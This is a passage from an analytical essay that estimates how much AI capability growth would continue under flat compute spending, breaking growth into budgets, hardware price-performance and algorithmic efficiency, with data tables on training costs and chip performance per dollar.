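# Why a cap on AI spending slows capability growth rather than halting it

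## What is a cap on AI spending, and what else drives capability growth?

A cap on AI spending is an upper limit on the money that developers can put into computing power for artificial intelligence. A law could impose one, but a company also reaches a cap when its investors refuse to fund a bigger data centre, and the whole industry must reach one eventually because no sector can outgrow the economy forever. Since 2020 developers have made their models more capable mainly by training them with more computing power, and they have paid for much of the increase with larger budgets. If budgets stopped rising, progress would probably slow rather than stop, because the same sum buys more computing each year as chips improve, and researchers keep finding methods that get better results from the same amount of computing. How much progress slows depends on how fast chips and methods improve, and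 on whether they would keep improving at that pace without rising budgets.

### Spending, hardware and algorithms

Engineers measure computation in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as a multiplication. A model's training compute is the number of FLOP used to train it, which equals the dollars spent on training times the FLOP each dollar buys. FLOP per dollar depends mostly on price-performance, the computing speed that one inflation-adjusted dollar buys. If a chip costs p dollars, performs s operations a second and does t seconds of useful work before its owner retires it, it delivers s × t / p FLOP per dollar, ignoring electricity. As long as t stays the same from one generation of chips to the next, FLOP per dollar grows at the same yearly rate as price-performance.

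Algorithmic efficiency is how much less compute a newer method needs to reach the same result as an older one. The Chinese company DeepSeek supplied a well-known example with its language model V3. In an essay on that model, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI, notes that V3 performed at least as well as Meta's Llama 3 405B on about a tenth of the training compute of comparable models. Relative to those models, DeepSeek's methods had an algorithmic efficiency of roughly ten. Training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, measured against a reference year, gives effective compute: the compute that a developer would have needed in the reference year to get the same result. So

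effective compute = spending × FLOP per dollar × algorithmic efficiency

Since the right-hand side is a product, the yearly growth factors multiply and their logarithms add:

log(growth of effective compute) = log(growth of spending) + log(growth of FLOP per dollar) + log(growth of algorithmic efficiency)

Suppose that spending triples each year, FLOP per dollar rises by half and algorithmic efficiency doubles (these numbers are made up). Effective compute then grows by a factor of 3 × 1.5 × 2 = 9 a year. If a developer holds spending constant, the factor falls to 1 × 1.5 × 2 = 3. After four years, that developer has 81 times the effective compute it started with, while a developer whose budget kept tripling has 6,561 times. The second developer reached 81 times after two years, so holding spending constant halves the speed of growth. It does so because spending accounted for half of the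 original growth on a logarithmic scale (log 3 is half of log 9).

A logarithmic scale makes sense here because measured capability has tended to rise linearly while compute has grown exponentially. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated in November 2026, training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number per model, has risen by a steady 14 points a year since September 2024. The identity is true by definition, but people can disagree about the size of the growth factors and about whether setting one of them to 1 would affect the other two.

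### Where the argument comes from

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, built this arithmetic into a forecasting model in 2020. Her draft report, *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*, forecast when a developer could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI with an impact comparable to the Industrial Revolution's. She first estimated how much compute the training would take with 2020 methods, using biological comparisons such as the computation a human brain performs from birth to adulthood. She then projected how fast better algorithms would lower that requirement, how fast the price of a FLOP would fall, and how much a developer would spend on a single training run. In the model, spending rises quickly until it reaches about one percent of the GDP of the largest economy, and then grows only as fast as that economy. The effective compute a developer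 can afford keeps growing after that, but more slowly, because hardware still gets cheaper and algorithms still improve.

Two years later, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University examined how long compute could keep growing at the pace of the 2010s. One of the largest models of 2020 had used 600,000 times as much compute as the 2012 model that made deep learning popular. CSET judged that such growth could not last because training had become expensive, chips were in limited supply, and very large runs caused congestion among processors. It expected researchers to turn to hardware and algorithmic efficiency, which it thought promising but "unlikely to fully offset" the slowdown in compute.

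CSET was too pessimistic about timing. Its report raised the possibility that the slowdown had already begun, but a 600,000-fold rise over eight years is a little more than fivefold a year, and Epoch AI's dashboard shows about the same rate since 2020. Developers raised the money because investors would pay more than CSET expected, so its error is weak evidence about what would happen once investors refused to increase spending.

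### Three meanings of "cap"

A cap on AI spending here means that a developer, or the whole industry, spends the same inflation-adjusted sum on compute each year. People also use "cap" for a limit on the budget of the largest training run. A developer whose total budget has stopped growing can still enlarge its biggest run for a while by taking compute away from other uses. Epoch AI, in an essay on why compute growth may slow, thinks that leading developers could keep training compute growing fivefold a year for another one or two years this way.

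Reallocating compute can help only so much. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, devoted at least 66% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 to training, research and internal use. If Anthropic stopped serving customers, it could increase that share by at most half, and only once. It could also concentrate its research compute on a single run, but that would leave less for experiments.

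Falling spending slows capability growth more than a cap does, because its growth factor is below 1 and offsets gains from hardware and algorithms. In the example above, spending would have to fall by two-thirds every year to cancel those gains completely.

The spending figures that companies report are mostly capital expenditure, the money they pay in a given year for buildings and equipment. A chip bought this year still works next year, so a company that buys the same number of chips every year owns more of them each year until it retires chips as fast as it buys them. Total computing power can therefore grow for several years under flat capital expenditure, even if chips never improve.

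### Where spending stood in late 2026

Spending was rising fast. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft planned capital expenditure of $720–740 billion for 2026 and had spent over $210 billion in the third quarter alone, 84% more than a year earlier. The yearly figure is nearly three times the level of two years before, according to *AI spending surge puts tech giants' cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026).

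These companies long paid for such purchases out of their operating cash flow. In June 2026 Epoch AI fitted trends to the quarterly filings of the same four companies and Oracle. Capital expenditure was growing by about 70% a year and operating cash flow by about 23%, so spending would overtake cash flow around the third quarter. It did so on schedule. *Big Tech returns smallest share of cash to shareholders in 15 years* (Murugaboopathy, 2026) reports that the five companies spent $556.9 billion over the first nine months of 2026 against $542.9 billion of operating cash flow, the first such shortfall in data going back to 2011. They cut share buybacks by 83%, and Amazon raised $48.1 billion of long-term debt in a single quarter. Running out of spare cash does not by itself hold spending flat, though. If the five companies could spend only their operating cash flow, and it kept to its trend,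 they could still raise spending by about 23% a year.

AI companies need outside money to build faster, and so far lenders have supplied it. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes how Anthropic announced a $50 billion building programme in November 2025, when its revenue was running at less than $9 billion a year. Lenders have since committed nearly the whole amount. The largest part, $34.5 billion, goes to a company that exists only to buy Google's AI chips and lease them to Anthropic for five years. The lease payments repay the debt. Broadcom, which benefits commercially as more of these chips are used, has promised to cover shortfalls on $30 billion of the debt if Anthropic defaults. Investors agreed to lend the remaining $4.5 billion without that promise, at 8.5% interest, compared with 5.75% on most of the protected debt. Epoch AI concludes that financing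 is unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute growth.

That seems right for the near term, but the lease payments still have to come out of revenue. Tom's Hardware puts the average cost of Anthropic's five largest compute deals at $103 billion a year once suppliers have delivered everything, more than twice the company's annual revenue at its second-quarter pace. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) reports that revenue rose from $4.7 billion in the first quarter to $11.6 billion in the second and $16.8 billion in the third. That growth is very fast, but it has slowed. A developer can borrow to spend more than it earns for a few years, provided its income eventually catches up.

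Investors are divided on how long this growth in spending can last. In a November Bank of America survey of fund managers, cited in PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* (2026), 52% expected at least one of the big cloud companies to announce a cut in capital spending within six months. In the analysts' consensus forecast in Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)*, spending reaches about $1.1 trillion in 2027 and then stays nearly flat, at between $1.1 and $1.2 trillion a year, until 2030. Forecasts four years out deserve little trust in an industry that has almost tripled its spending in two, but they show that a plateau is now an ordinary expectation.

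### Why growth might taper

A plateau could also arrive gradually. In its essay on slowing compute growth, Epoch AI starts from the uncertainty of investors. Nobody knows what a thousandfold larger cluster would earn, so investors prefer to fund a tenfold step, wait for the resulting product, look at the revenue and then decide on the next step. The wait gets longer as the steps get bigger, because each new scale brings in something slower to build. Epoch AI estimates these lead times:

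| What the developer needs | Investment in compute | Lead time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rented chips | under $30 million | about zero |
| Purchased chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about half a year |
| A new data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| A very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| A major upgrade of a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

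Each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to the wait. When Epoch AI made the estimate, OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute, and that amount was growing about 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, a trillion-dollar cluster would arrive around 2030, but the lengthening waits would delay it to about 2035.

The length of the delay is uncertain. Near its end, the essay gives a central estimate of eight months per tenfold step but says it could be four. xAI built its Colossus data centre in 122 days, when one to two years is typical. Later data are also mixed on whether growth is slowing. The computing power of newly sold AI chips has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023, according to Epoch AI's dashboard. But Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that compute spending is growing threefold a year at OpenAI and fourfold at Anthropic, so neither developer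 yet shows the expected slowdown.

### Better algorithms can raise the budget

Spending probably depends on hardware and algorithms, though the discussion so far has treated it as independent of them. Epoch AI's essay on DeepSeek argues that cheaper training leads developers to buy more chips, contrary to what many commentators predicted after DeepSeek released its cheaply trained models. Better algorithms make AI cheaper, and their effect on total spending depends on how buyers respond. If the price of an AI service halves and customers buy more than twice as much, spending rises. Better algorithms also raise the expected performance of the largest training runs, which makes those runs more attractive to fund.

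As evidence, the essay notes that spending on AI compute rose more than a thousandfold during years of rapid algorithmic progress. This shows that efficiency doesn't always reduce spending, but not that efficiency caused the rise, since investors had other reasons for enthusiasm. The essay's longer history of computing is mixed evidence. As computing got cheaper, computers grew from a negligible share of the economy in 1959 to about 1% of GDP in 2000, but their share fell after the dot-com crash even though computing kept getting cheaper. The essay attributes the fall to saturated consumer markets.

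The argument about a cap assumes a flat budget to isolate the capability growth that would remain without rising spending, but actual budgets may change. Progress under a flat budget could produce a model so useful that investors increase their funding again. In a saturated market, the same progress could lead developers to spend less. Progress also depends on spending, because researchers need compute for the experiments that lead to better algorithms.

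Even under the most optimistic assumptions about demand, spending on compute has a ceiling. If AI could replace human workers in general, businesses might spend as much on compute as they now pay in wages, according to the essay. Wages make up about 60% of US GDP and all computing hardware about 0.6%, so spending could rise a hundredfold. Cloud companies have been raising their capital expenditure by 70% a year. At that rate, spending would reach the ceiling in about nine years, unless the economy began to grow much faster.

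## How much past growth in training compute came from bigger budgets?

A cap takes away whatever rising budgets used to contribute, so its effect depends on how large that contribution was. On Epoch AI's dashboard, the cost of training leading language models has grown 3.5-fold a year, compared with the fivefold growth in their training compute since 2020. The log share of spending, meaning its part of that growth on a logarithmic scale, is

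log 3.5 / log 5 ≈ 78%

The other 22% came from growth in FLOP per dollar, which rose by a factor of 5 / 3.5 ≈ 1.43 a year. Both percentages refer to training compute alone. Better algorithms raised effective compute further, so spending accounts for a smaller share of the growth in effective compute.

Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of the five largest models has risen about 10,000-fold since 2020. At the yearly rates above, higher spending contributed a factor of about 1,300 and more FLOP per dollar contributed a factor of about 8. A developer that had kept its 2020 budget could therefore have increased its training compute only about eightfold.

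Epoch AI's 90% interval for growth in training compute is fourfold to sixfold a year. If costs grew 3.5-fold a year, spending would account for 90% of the growth in compute at the low end and 70% at the high end. The true uncertainty is probably smaller, because anyone who overestimates the compute of a training run will usually overestimate its cost too. The cost figure is harder to judge, since Epoch AI doesn't explain on the dashboard how it estimated it. In its favour, the implied gain in FLOP per dollar is 43% a year, close to the 49% a year that Epoch AI finds for AI chips since 2023. But an older study with a fully documented method points to a smaller share for spending.

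### How to price a training run

Developers rarely publish what a training run cost. The cost is also ambiguous, because a developer that owns its chips had them before the run and can still use them afterwards. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, charge each run for the value that its chips lose while it lasts, which accountants call the amortised cost. They assume that chips lose value only because newer ones offer more computing per dollar, and they set that loss at 0.14 orders of magnitude a year, or about 28%. The calculation has two steps:

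value per chip at the start = purchase cost / 10^(0.14 × years since the chip became available)

cost of the run ≈ value per chip at the start × chip-hours / 8,760 × 0.32

A chip-hour is one chip running for one hour, and a year has 8,760 hours. Multiplying the loss of 0.14 by the natural logarithm of 10 converts it into a continuous yearly rate of 0.32. The purchase cost includes servers and networking, and the study adds electricity separately.

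Suppose that a developer buys 10,000 chips at $30,000 each, starts training a year after the chips became available and trains for 90 days (these numbers are also made up). Each chip is worth about $21,700 when training starts. The run takes 21.6 million chip-hours and costs about $17 million before electricity, although the developer paid $300 million for the cluster. The gap is similar for real models. Cottier and colleagues estimate that the hardware for OpenAI's GPT-4 cost $800 million to acquire, but that the training run cost $40 million.

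They applied this method to 41 models released up to the end of 2023, each among the ten most compute-intensive at its release. Training costs grew 2.4-fold a year from 2016, with a 90% interval of 2.0 to 2.9. When they used cloud rental prices instead, costs were about twice as high on average but grew at nearly the same rate, 2.5-fold a year. Assuming that hardware lost value much faster, at 0.3 orders of magnitude a year, raised costs by 30% on average and again did not significantly change their growth rate.

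Individual cost estimates can be badly wrong. Judging by Meta's training log, its model OPT-175B cost about $2 million to train, nearly three times the amortised estimate of $700,000. But if a method gets every cost wrong by the same proportion, the growth rate it gives is still right. The 2.4-fold figure also leaves out salaries. In the four models for which Cottier and colleagues estimated the full cost of development, research staff made up 29% to 49% of it. That proportion changed little between GPT-3 and GPT-4, so including staff would probably not alter the trend much.

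Epoch AI estimates that training compute for models in the top ten has grown 4.17-fold a year since 2018. Cost growth of 2.4-fold a year over a similar period accounts for 61% of that growth on a log scale. FLOP per dollar must then have risen by a factor of about 1.75 a year, rather than 1.43.

### Why the older series gives a smaller share

Most of the difference seems to come from Google's chips. Google trains its models on its own processors, called TPUs, which it rents out but doesn't sell, so they have no purchase price. Cottier and colleagues based a low estimate on the manufacturing cost of a comparable Nvidia chip and a high estimate on the selling price of Nvidia-type hardware with equal performance. The high estimates are about four to five times the low ones. The team used the geometric mean of the two, roughly $5,000 per chip for each of the four TPU generations they considered.

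Excluding the models that depend on these guesses raises cost growth from 2.4-fold to 3.0-fold a year. If compute growth is kept the same, spending's share becomes 77%, almost exactly the dashboard's figure. The comparison isn't quite fair, because it removes TPU-trained models from the cost trend but not from the compute trend. It also leaves only 22 models.

Some of the saving from TPUs is also real. In Epoch AI's extended cost data, which runs to 2025, Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra used more than twice as much compute as GPT-4 at three-quarters of the estimated cost. A company that designs its own chips avoids paying Nvidia's profit margin. But it can only make that switch once, so in-house chips raise FLOP per dollar for a few years and then stop adding to its growth.

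Number formats may explain some of the rest. A chip does more operations per second on 16-bit numbers than on 32-bit ones, but a FLOP count treats both kinds of operation the same. In the hardware price data that Cottier and colleagues collected, Nvidia's V100 of 2018 was 6.6 times as fast as its P100 of 2016 in 16-bit arithmetic, for twice the price. The V100 had circuits dedicated to the matrix multiplications that dominate AI training. A cost series includes that jump if it starts in 2016 but not if it starts in 2020.

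Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* puts the total gain from lower-precision formats at eightfold over ten years, an average of 23% a year. Cottier and colleagues based their depreciation rate on 32-bit price-performance growing about 38% a year. Combined, these rates mean that FLOP per dollar grows by a factor of about 1.70 a year, close to the 1.75 that the older series implies.

The fit may be a coincidence, however, because compute per dollar grew more slowly for models trained on Nvidia chips. Dividing compute by cost in Epoch AI's table gives about 33 quadrillion FLOP per dollar for Google's translation system GNMT in 2016, 155 quadrillion for GPT-3 in 2020 and 1,000 quadrillion for xAI's Grok 4 in 2025. Compute per dollar therefore grew about 1.5-fold a year from 2016 to 2020 and 1.4-fold a year from 2020 to 2025. Three models are weak evidence, but they suggest that the starting year matters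 less than how TPUs are treated.

Spending's share can also be estimated by taking both compute and cost from the same two models, GPT-3 and Grok 4. Grok 4 used about 1,600 times as much compute as GPT-3 and cost about 250 times as much, which gives spending a share of 75%. The table rounds costs to one significant figure, and that alone means the share could be anywhere from 70% to 80%. Compute grew 4.2-fold per year and cost grew 2.9-fold, both slower than the dashboard's rates, but the split between spending and FLOP per dollar is nearly the same.

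The estimate of cost growth also depends on which models are included. Expensive systems early in a series make later cost growth look slower. The cost table lists DeepMind's Go-playing program AlphaGo Zero at $600,000, three times the cost of GNMT for a tenth of the compute. Epoch AI left out AlphaGo Zero and the related AlphaGo Master when it fitted its trend for training compute, because they distorted the result. The dashboard avoids this problem because it covers only language models.

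Finally, developers may have learned to keep their chips busier. Utilisation, the fraction of a chip's theoretical speed that a training run achieves, rose by about 10% a year among the 22 models for which Epoch AI had data, with a 90% interval of 0% to 20%. Higher utilisation raises FLOP per dollar without better chips, but utilisation can't exceed 100%.

An even older estimate implies a high share for spending, but it isn't independent evidence and can't settle the disagreement, because it assumes the growth in FLOP per dollar instead of measuring it. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* estimates costs by dividing each model's compute by a smooth trend in price-performance. It finds that costs grew by 0.49 orders of magnitude a year, or 3.1-fold, between 2009 and 2022. Epoch AI puts the growth of training compute since 2010 at 4.4-fold a year, so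 spending would account for 76% of that growth.

### More chips, longer runs, faster chips

It is possible to check the split without estimating the cost of each run. Training compute equals the number of chips, times how long they run, times the speed of each chip, adjusted for utilisation. Epoch AI fitted a separate trend to each of these for leading models since 2018:

| Factor | Yearly growth | 10th–90th percentile | Log share |
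| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Number of chips | 1.69× | 1.50–1.91× | 41% |
| Training time | 1.53× | 1.37–1.71× | 33% |
| Speed per chip | 1.41× | 1.36–1.48× | 27% |

The three growth factors multiply to 3.65, less than the 4.17-fold growth in training compute, because many models lack data on at least one factor. Among models with data on all three, the product grew 4.27-fold a year, close to the growth in training compute.

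A company that rents chips pays by the chip-hour, so doubling either the number of chips or the length of a training run doubles its bill. A company that owns its chips bears the cost through depreciation and through losing the chance to use them for something else. Chip-hours grew by a factor of 1.69 × 1.53 ≈ 2.6 a year, which accounts for 73% of the growth in compute. If the price of a chip-hour had stayed constant, higher spending would also account for 73% of that growth.

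Epoch AI finds that training time for leading language models has grown by about 40% a year since 2020. Developers that own their chips may have managed some of this increase without buying more, by moving chips from other projects.

The price of a chip-hour hasn't been constant, because faster chips tend to cost more. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) covers more than 500 computing clusters from 2019 to 2025. In the leading clusters, speed per chip and the number of chips each grew 1.6-fold a year, and total performance grew 2.5-fold. Hardware cost grew 1.9-fold a year, so the cost per chip rose by about 19% a year. Speed per dollar therefore grew by a factor of 2.5 / 1.9 ≈ 1.32 a year, compared with 1.6 for speed per chip. Part of the gain in speed per chip came from spending more on each chip.

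Spending has a log share of 70% in these clusters. This figure leaves out training time, because a cluster's performance doesn't depend on how long a developer uses it for one model. Including the 40% yearly growth in training time in both compute and spending makes compute grow 3.5-fold a year and spending about 2.7-fold, which raises the share to 78%. The rising cost per chip also supports the suspicion about TPUs. If chip-hours grew 2.6-fold a year and each became more expensive, training costs must have grown faster than 2.6-fold. Cottier and colleagues' estimate without TPUs (3.0-fold) fits that better than their main one (2.4-fold). But the dataset covers only an estimated 10–20% of global AI computing performance, and the leading clusters don't match the leading models one for one.

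Epoch AI's breakdown is fairly stable across different samples. When it looked at the top five models instead of the top ten, the share of compute growth that came from using more chips rose from 40% to 48%, so the leading developers may have depended even more on buying hardware. Starting the analysis in 2017 raised the estimated growth in speed per chip from 1.4-fold to 1.6-fold a year, as one would expect if the arrival of chips like the V100 caused a jump.

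### The whole chip market

Sales of AI chips provide another check that doesn't depend on guesses about particular training runs. The computing power sold has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, while price-performance has risen 1.49-fold a year, so spending on chips must have grown by a factor of 2.5 / 1.49 ≈ 1.7 a year. That is close to the 70% yearly growth in the cloud companies' capital expenditure. On a log scale, spending then accounts for only 56% of the growth in computing power sold.

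Part of the reason is timing. According to Epoch AI, price-performance was nearly flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. A window of under three years that includes one large jump can easily overstate hardware's long-run contribution. Sales growth is also uncertain. Epoch AI sees signs of a further slowdown, but they aren't statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia began recording sales of its next generation, Rubin.

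More importantly, most AI chips don't belong to the developers of leading models. Epoch AI's research listing, *AI scaling*, includes an estimate that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20–30% of global AI compute in 2025. Leading developers' spending has grown much faster than the market. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. If Anthropic and OpenAI get 1.49 times as much computing per dollar each year, their fourfold and threefold annual growth in compute spending accounts for 78% and 73% of the growth in their compute, measured on a log scale. These budgets also pay for serving customers, so they are only a rough guide to training.

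The comparison also shows that leading developers have grown partly by taking a larger share of the chips the industry makes. This can't continue for long. If a group of developers used a quarter of the world's AI compute, and its use grew 4.5-fold a year while the world total grew 2.5-fold, the group would need all of the world's AI compute in less than two and a half years.

### What range is defensible?

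The table collects the estimates. Where the period for costs differs from the period for compute, it gives both.

| Estimate | Period | Population | Compute growth per year | Spending growth per year | Log share of spending |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Epoch AI, dashboard | Since 2020 | Leading language models | 5× | 3.5× | 78% |
| Cottier and colleagues, without TPUs | Cost 2016–2023, compute since 2018 | Top ten models by compute | 4.2× | 3.0× | 77% |
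| GPT-3 to Grok 4 | 2020–2025 | Two models | 4.2× | 2.9× | 75% |
| Chip-hours at a constant price | Since 2018 | Top ten models by compute | 3.65× | 2.6× | 73% |
| Pilz and colleagues | 2019–2025 | Leading clusters, ignoring training time | 2.5× | 1.9× | 70% |
| Cottier and colleagues, all models | Cost 2016–2023, compute since 2018 | Top ten models by compute | 4.2× | 2.4× | 61% |
| Chip sales | Since 2024 for sales, since 2023 for price-performance | All AI chips | 2.5× | 1.7× | 56% |

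For leading models, it is defensible to attribute between 60% and 80% of the growth in training compute to bigger budgets, and about 75% is the best single guess for the years since 2020. The 56% from chip sales is a good estimate for the industry as a whole, but not for the largest training runs. The 61% figure does cover those runs, and it could be right if Google's chips are as cheap as Cottier and colleagues assumed. The agreement among the higher figures is weaker evidence than it looks, because researchers at Epoch AI produced nearly all of the underlying data, and an error in their databases would affect several figures at once.

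Uncertainty about spending's share of the growth makes it harder to predict what a cap would do. If training compute grows fivefold a year and spending accounts for 80% of that growth, FLOP per dollar grows by a factor of about 1.4 a year, and after five years a flat budget would buy a training run about 5 times as large as at the start. If spending accounts for 60%, the factor is 1.9, and the same budget would buy a run about 25 times as large.

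## How much more computing does a fixed sum buy each year?

On a flat budget, training compute can grow only as fast as FLOP per dollar, and most of that growth has to come from better chips. Epoch AI has the most direct measurement of how fast chips improve. For each quarter from 2023 to 2025, it adds up the performance of all the AI chips sold and divides the total by what buyers paid for them, in constant 2025 dollars:

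performance per dollar = sum of (performance × units sold) / sum of (price × units sold)

Performance here means a chip's peak speed multiplied by the length, in bits, of the numbers it works on. An 8-bit operation counts half as much as a 16-bit one, so a chip doesn't normally score higher just because it runs faster on shorter numbers.

The table shows the calculation for the last quarter of 2025. Performance per dollar is relative to Nvidia's H100 at its 2025 price, which counts as 1. The GB200 and GB300 belong to Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, Trainium2 is Amazon's own chip, and the TPU v6e is Google's.

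| Chip | Spending ($ billion) | Performance per dollar | Computing bought |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GB300 | 32.0 | 2.33 | 74.6 |
| GB200 | 15.5 | 1.76 | 27.3 |
| H100 and H200 | 0.6 | 1.00 | 0.6 |
| TPU v6e | 1.6 | 5.88 | 9.6 |
| Trainium2 | 1.3 | 4.38 | 5.9 |
| Others | 9.0 | 2.42 | 21.8 |
| Total | 60.1 | 2.33 | 139.8 |

Buyers spent $60 billion and got as much computing as $140 billion would have bought in H100s, or 2.33 times as much per dollar. In the first quarter of 2023, the ratio was 0.92. Epoch AI fitted an exponential trend to all twelve quarters to get its figure of 49% a year, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%. Without the adjustment for inflation, the rate is 45%.

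Most of the growth came with the switch to Blackwell after mid-2024. Until then, performance per dollar rose by only 6% a year. Prices of existing chips fall slowly (Epoch AI puts the H100 at $30,000 in 2023 and $26,000 in 2025), so average performance per dollar rises mainly when a new generation arrives. A developer on a flat budget should therefore expect little improvement for a year or two, then a jump.

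### Why 49% is probably too high

The GB300 accounted for more than half of spending in that last quarter, so the trend depends heavily on how one counts its speed. Epoch AI puts its performance at about 200 times that of the P100, Nvidia's flagship of 2016. The P100 could do 19 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives a score of 19 × 16 = 304, and 200 times that is about 61,000. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) lists two speeds for the B300, a chip of the same generation as the GB300. It does 14,000 trillion 4-bit operations a second or 4,500 trillion 8-bit ones, for scores of 56,000 and 36,000. Epoch AI must have used the 4-bit speed, since only that score comes close to 61,000.

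On most Nvidia chips, the choice of number format hardly matters, because halving the number of bits roughly doubles the speed and leaves the score unchanged. But the B300 is about three times as fast in 4-bit as in 8-bit arithmetic, so its 4-bit score is higher. Developers use 4-bit numbers more for running models than for training them, so that score overstates what a training budget buys. At its 8-bit speed, the GB300 would offer about 1.5 times the H100's performance per dollar instead of 2.33 times. Refitting the trend to Epoch AI's quarterly table with only that change lowers growth from 49% to about 40% a year.

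The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, also supports the lower figure. It estimates that advanced chips of the H100's generation deliver about 70% as much training performance per dollar as Blackwell. That would give Blackwell about 1.4 times their performance per dollar, close to the corrected figure for the GB300 and well below the original one.

Comparing single chips over a longer period gives less weight to the switch to Blackwell. Epoch AI calculates that the GB300 is about 37 times as cost-effective as the P100, or 49% a year over nine years. Using the GB300's 8-bit speed, the gain is about 24-fold, or 42% a year. But the V100 alone, with its new matrix circuits, more than tripled speed per dollar. Nvidia has since enlarged and improved those circuits, but the gain from introducing them cannot be repeated. The remaining gain, over the eight years from the V100 to the GB300,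 is about sevenfold, or 28% a year.

Several other limitations probably matter less for the growth rate. Epoch AI uses the speeds on specification sheets, which real workloads don't reach, but this doesn't affect growth if workloads reach the same fraction of those speeds on every generation of chips. It also leaves out the price of the server around the chip, which matters only if servers get more expensive or cheaper relative to chips. Electricity costs also matter only if they change relative to spending on chips. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), a dollar's worth of chips has drawn about the same power over time, because energy efficiency has improved at roughly the same rate as price-performance. The electricity bill should therefore stay roughly proportional to spending on chips as long as power prices don't change.

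Google's and Amazon's chips seem to offer unusually large amounts of computing per dollar because Epoch AI prices them near the cost of making them, while Nvidia's prices include its profit. The TPU v6e and Trainium2 together made up only 5% of spending and 11% of the computing bought in the last quarter of 2025, so this difference in pricing can't explain much of the growth. It would distort the trend more if buyers were rapidly moving to in-house chips.

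### What longer records show

Del Sozzo and colleagues collected data on 102 Nvidia data-centre GPUs released between 2007 and 2025. (GPUs, or graphics processing units, are the type of chip on which developers train most AI models.) They find that speed in 16-bit arithmetic doubled every 1.43 years, while launch prices doubled every 5.03 years. Since speed per dollar is speed divided by price, its doublings per year are the difference between the two rates:

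1/1.43 − 1/5.03 ≈ 0.50 doublings a year

Speed per dollar therefore doubled about every two years, or grew 41% a year. The team also fitted a trend directly to the chips whose prices it knew, about two-thirds of the total, and got 40.8%. Both figures are in nominal dollars. US inflation averaged about 2.5% a year over the period, so growth in constant dollars would be about 44%.

Earlier estimates from Epoch AI's researchers were lower. Del Sozzo and colleagues give two reasons why their figure is 41% and one of Epoch AI's is 30%. Epoch AI included about 170 devices, many of which AI developers seldom use, and it analysed the speed of matrix circuits separately from that of ordinary arithmetic circuits. Del Sozzo and colleagues treat the switch to matrix circuits as part of the trend, because both kinds of circuit compete for space on the same chip.

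Their approach seems better for describing the past, because developers of large models did buy data-centre GPUs and switch to the faster circuits. The lower figure may be a better guide to what a flat budget would buy in future, because it leaves out most of the gain from that switch.

| Estimate | Period | Growth in performance per dollar |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Epoch AI, all AI chips sold | 2023–2025 | 49% |
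| The same, with the GB300 at its 8-bit speed | 2023–2025 | about 40% |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues, 16-bit | 2007–2025 | 41% (nominal) |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues, 32-bit | 2007–2025 | 31% (nominal) |
| Cottier and colleagues, 32-bit | rate assumed for depreciation | 38% |
| Epoch AI, across chip generations | since the early 2010s | 32% |
| Epoch AI, earlier study of about 170 devices | as cited by Del Sozzo and colleagues | 30% |

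Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has presented a much higher figure, a thousandfold gain in AI computing over eight years, or 138% a year. This compares the P100's speed on 16-bit numbers with a Blackwell chip's speed on 4-bit numbers, and it counts a feature that doubles the nominal speed by skipping zeros. It also measures speed per chip, ignoring price. Del Sozzo and colleagues object that numbers can't keep getting shorter, so the trend would be a misleading forecast even if one accepted it as a description of the past.

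Smaller number formats did help developers in the past, and the price-performance figures in the table mostly exclude that gain. A developer that moved its training from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers got about twice as many FLOP per dollar on the same chip. Epoch AI now thinks designers have captured most of the easy gains, since common formats have already shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or 4 and have little or no room to shrink further. On a flat budget, FLOP per dollar should therefore grow about as fast as price-performance, which means about 40% a year if the trend of the past two decades continues, and perhaps 30% without another change as large as the matrix circuits. Attributing only 60% of past compute growth to spending implies that FLOP per dollar grew 90% a year, a rate that looks hard to sustain.

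### Memory improves more slowly than speed

A chip can only calculate as fast as it receives data. Its memory bandwidth is the number of bytes it can move between memory and processor each second. For a given piece of work, assuming that the chip can calculate and fetch data at the same time,

time needed = the larger of (operations / speed) and (bytes moved / bandwidth)

Suppose a chip does 1,000 trillion operations a second and moves 4 trillion bytes a second (round numbers for illustration). It has to do at least 250 operations on each byte it fetches, or it will sit idle waiting for data. In the main phase of training, it processes thousands of words together and uses each of the model's parameters many times after fetching it, so computing speed is usually the limit. But when a model writes an answer for a single user, the chip has to read all the active parameters to produce each token,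 a word or part of a word. If each parameter takes up one byte, the chip does about two operations per byte and runs at less than 1% of its peak speed. Serving many users together lets the chip use each parameter for all of them after reading it once. But each user's conversation still takes up its own memory, which the chip has to read separately.

Del Sozzo and colleagues find that bandwidth doubled every 3.41 years, less than half as fast as speed. Subtracting the growth in price as before gives

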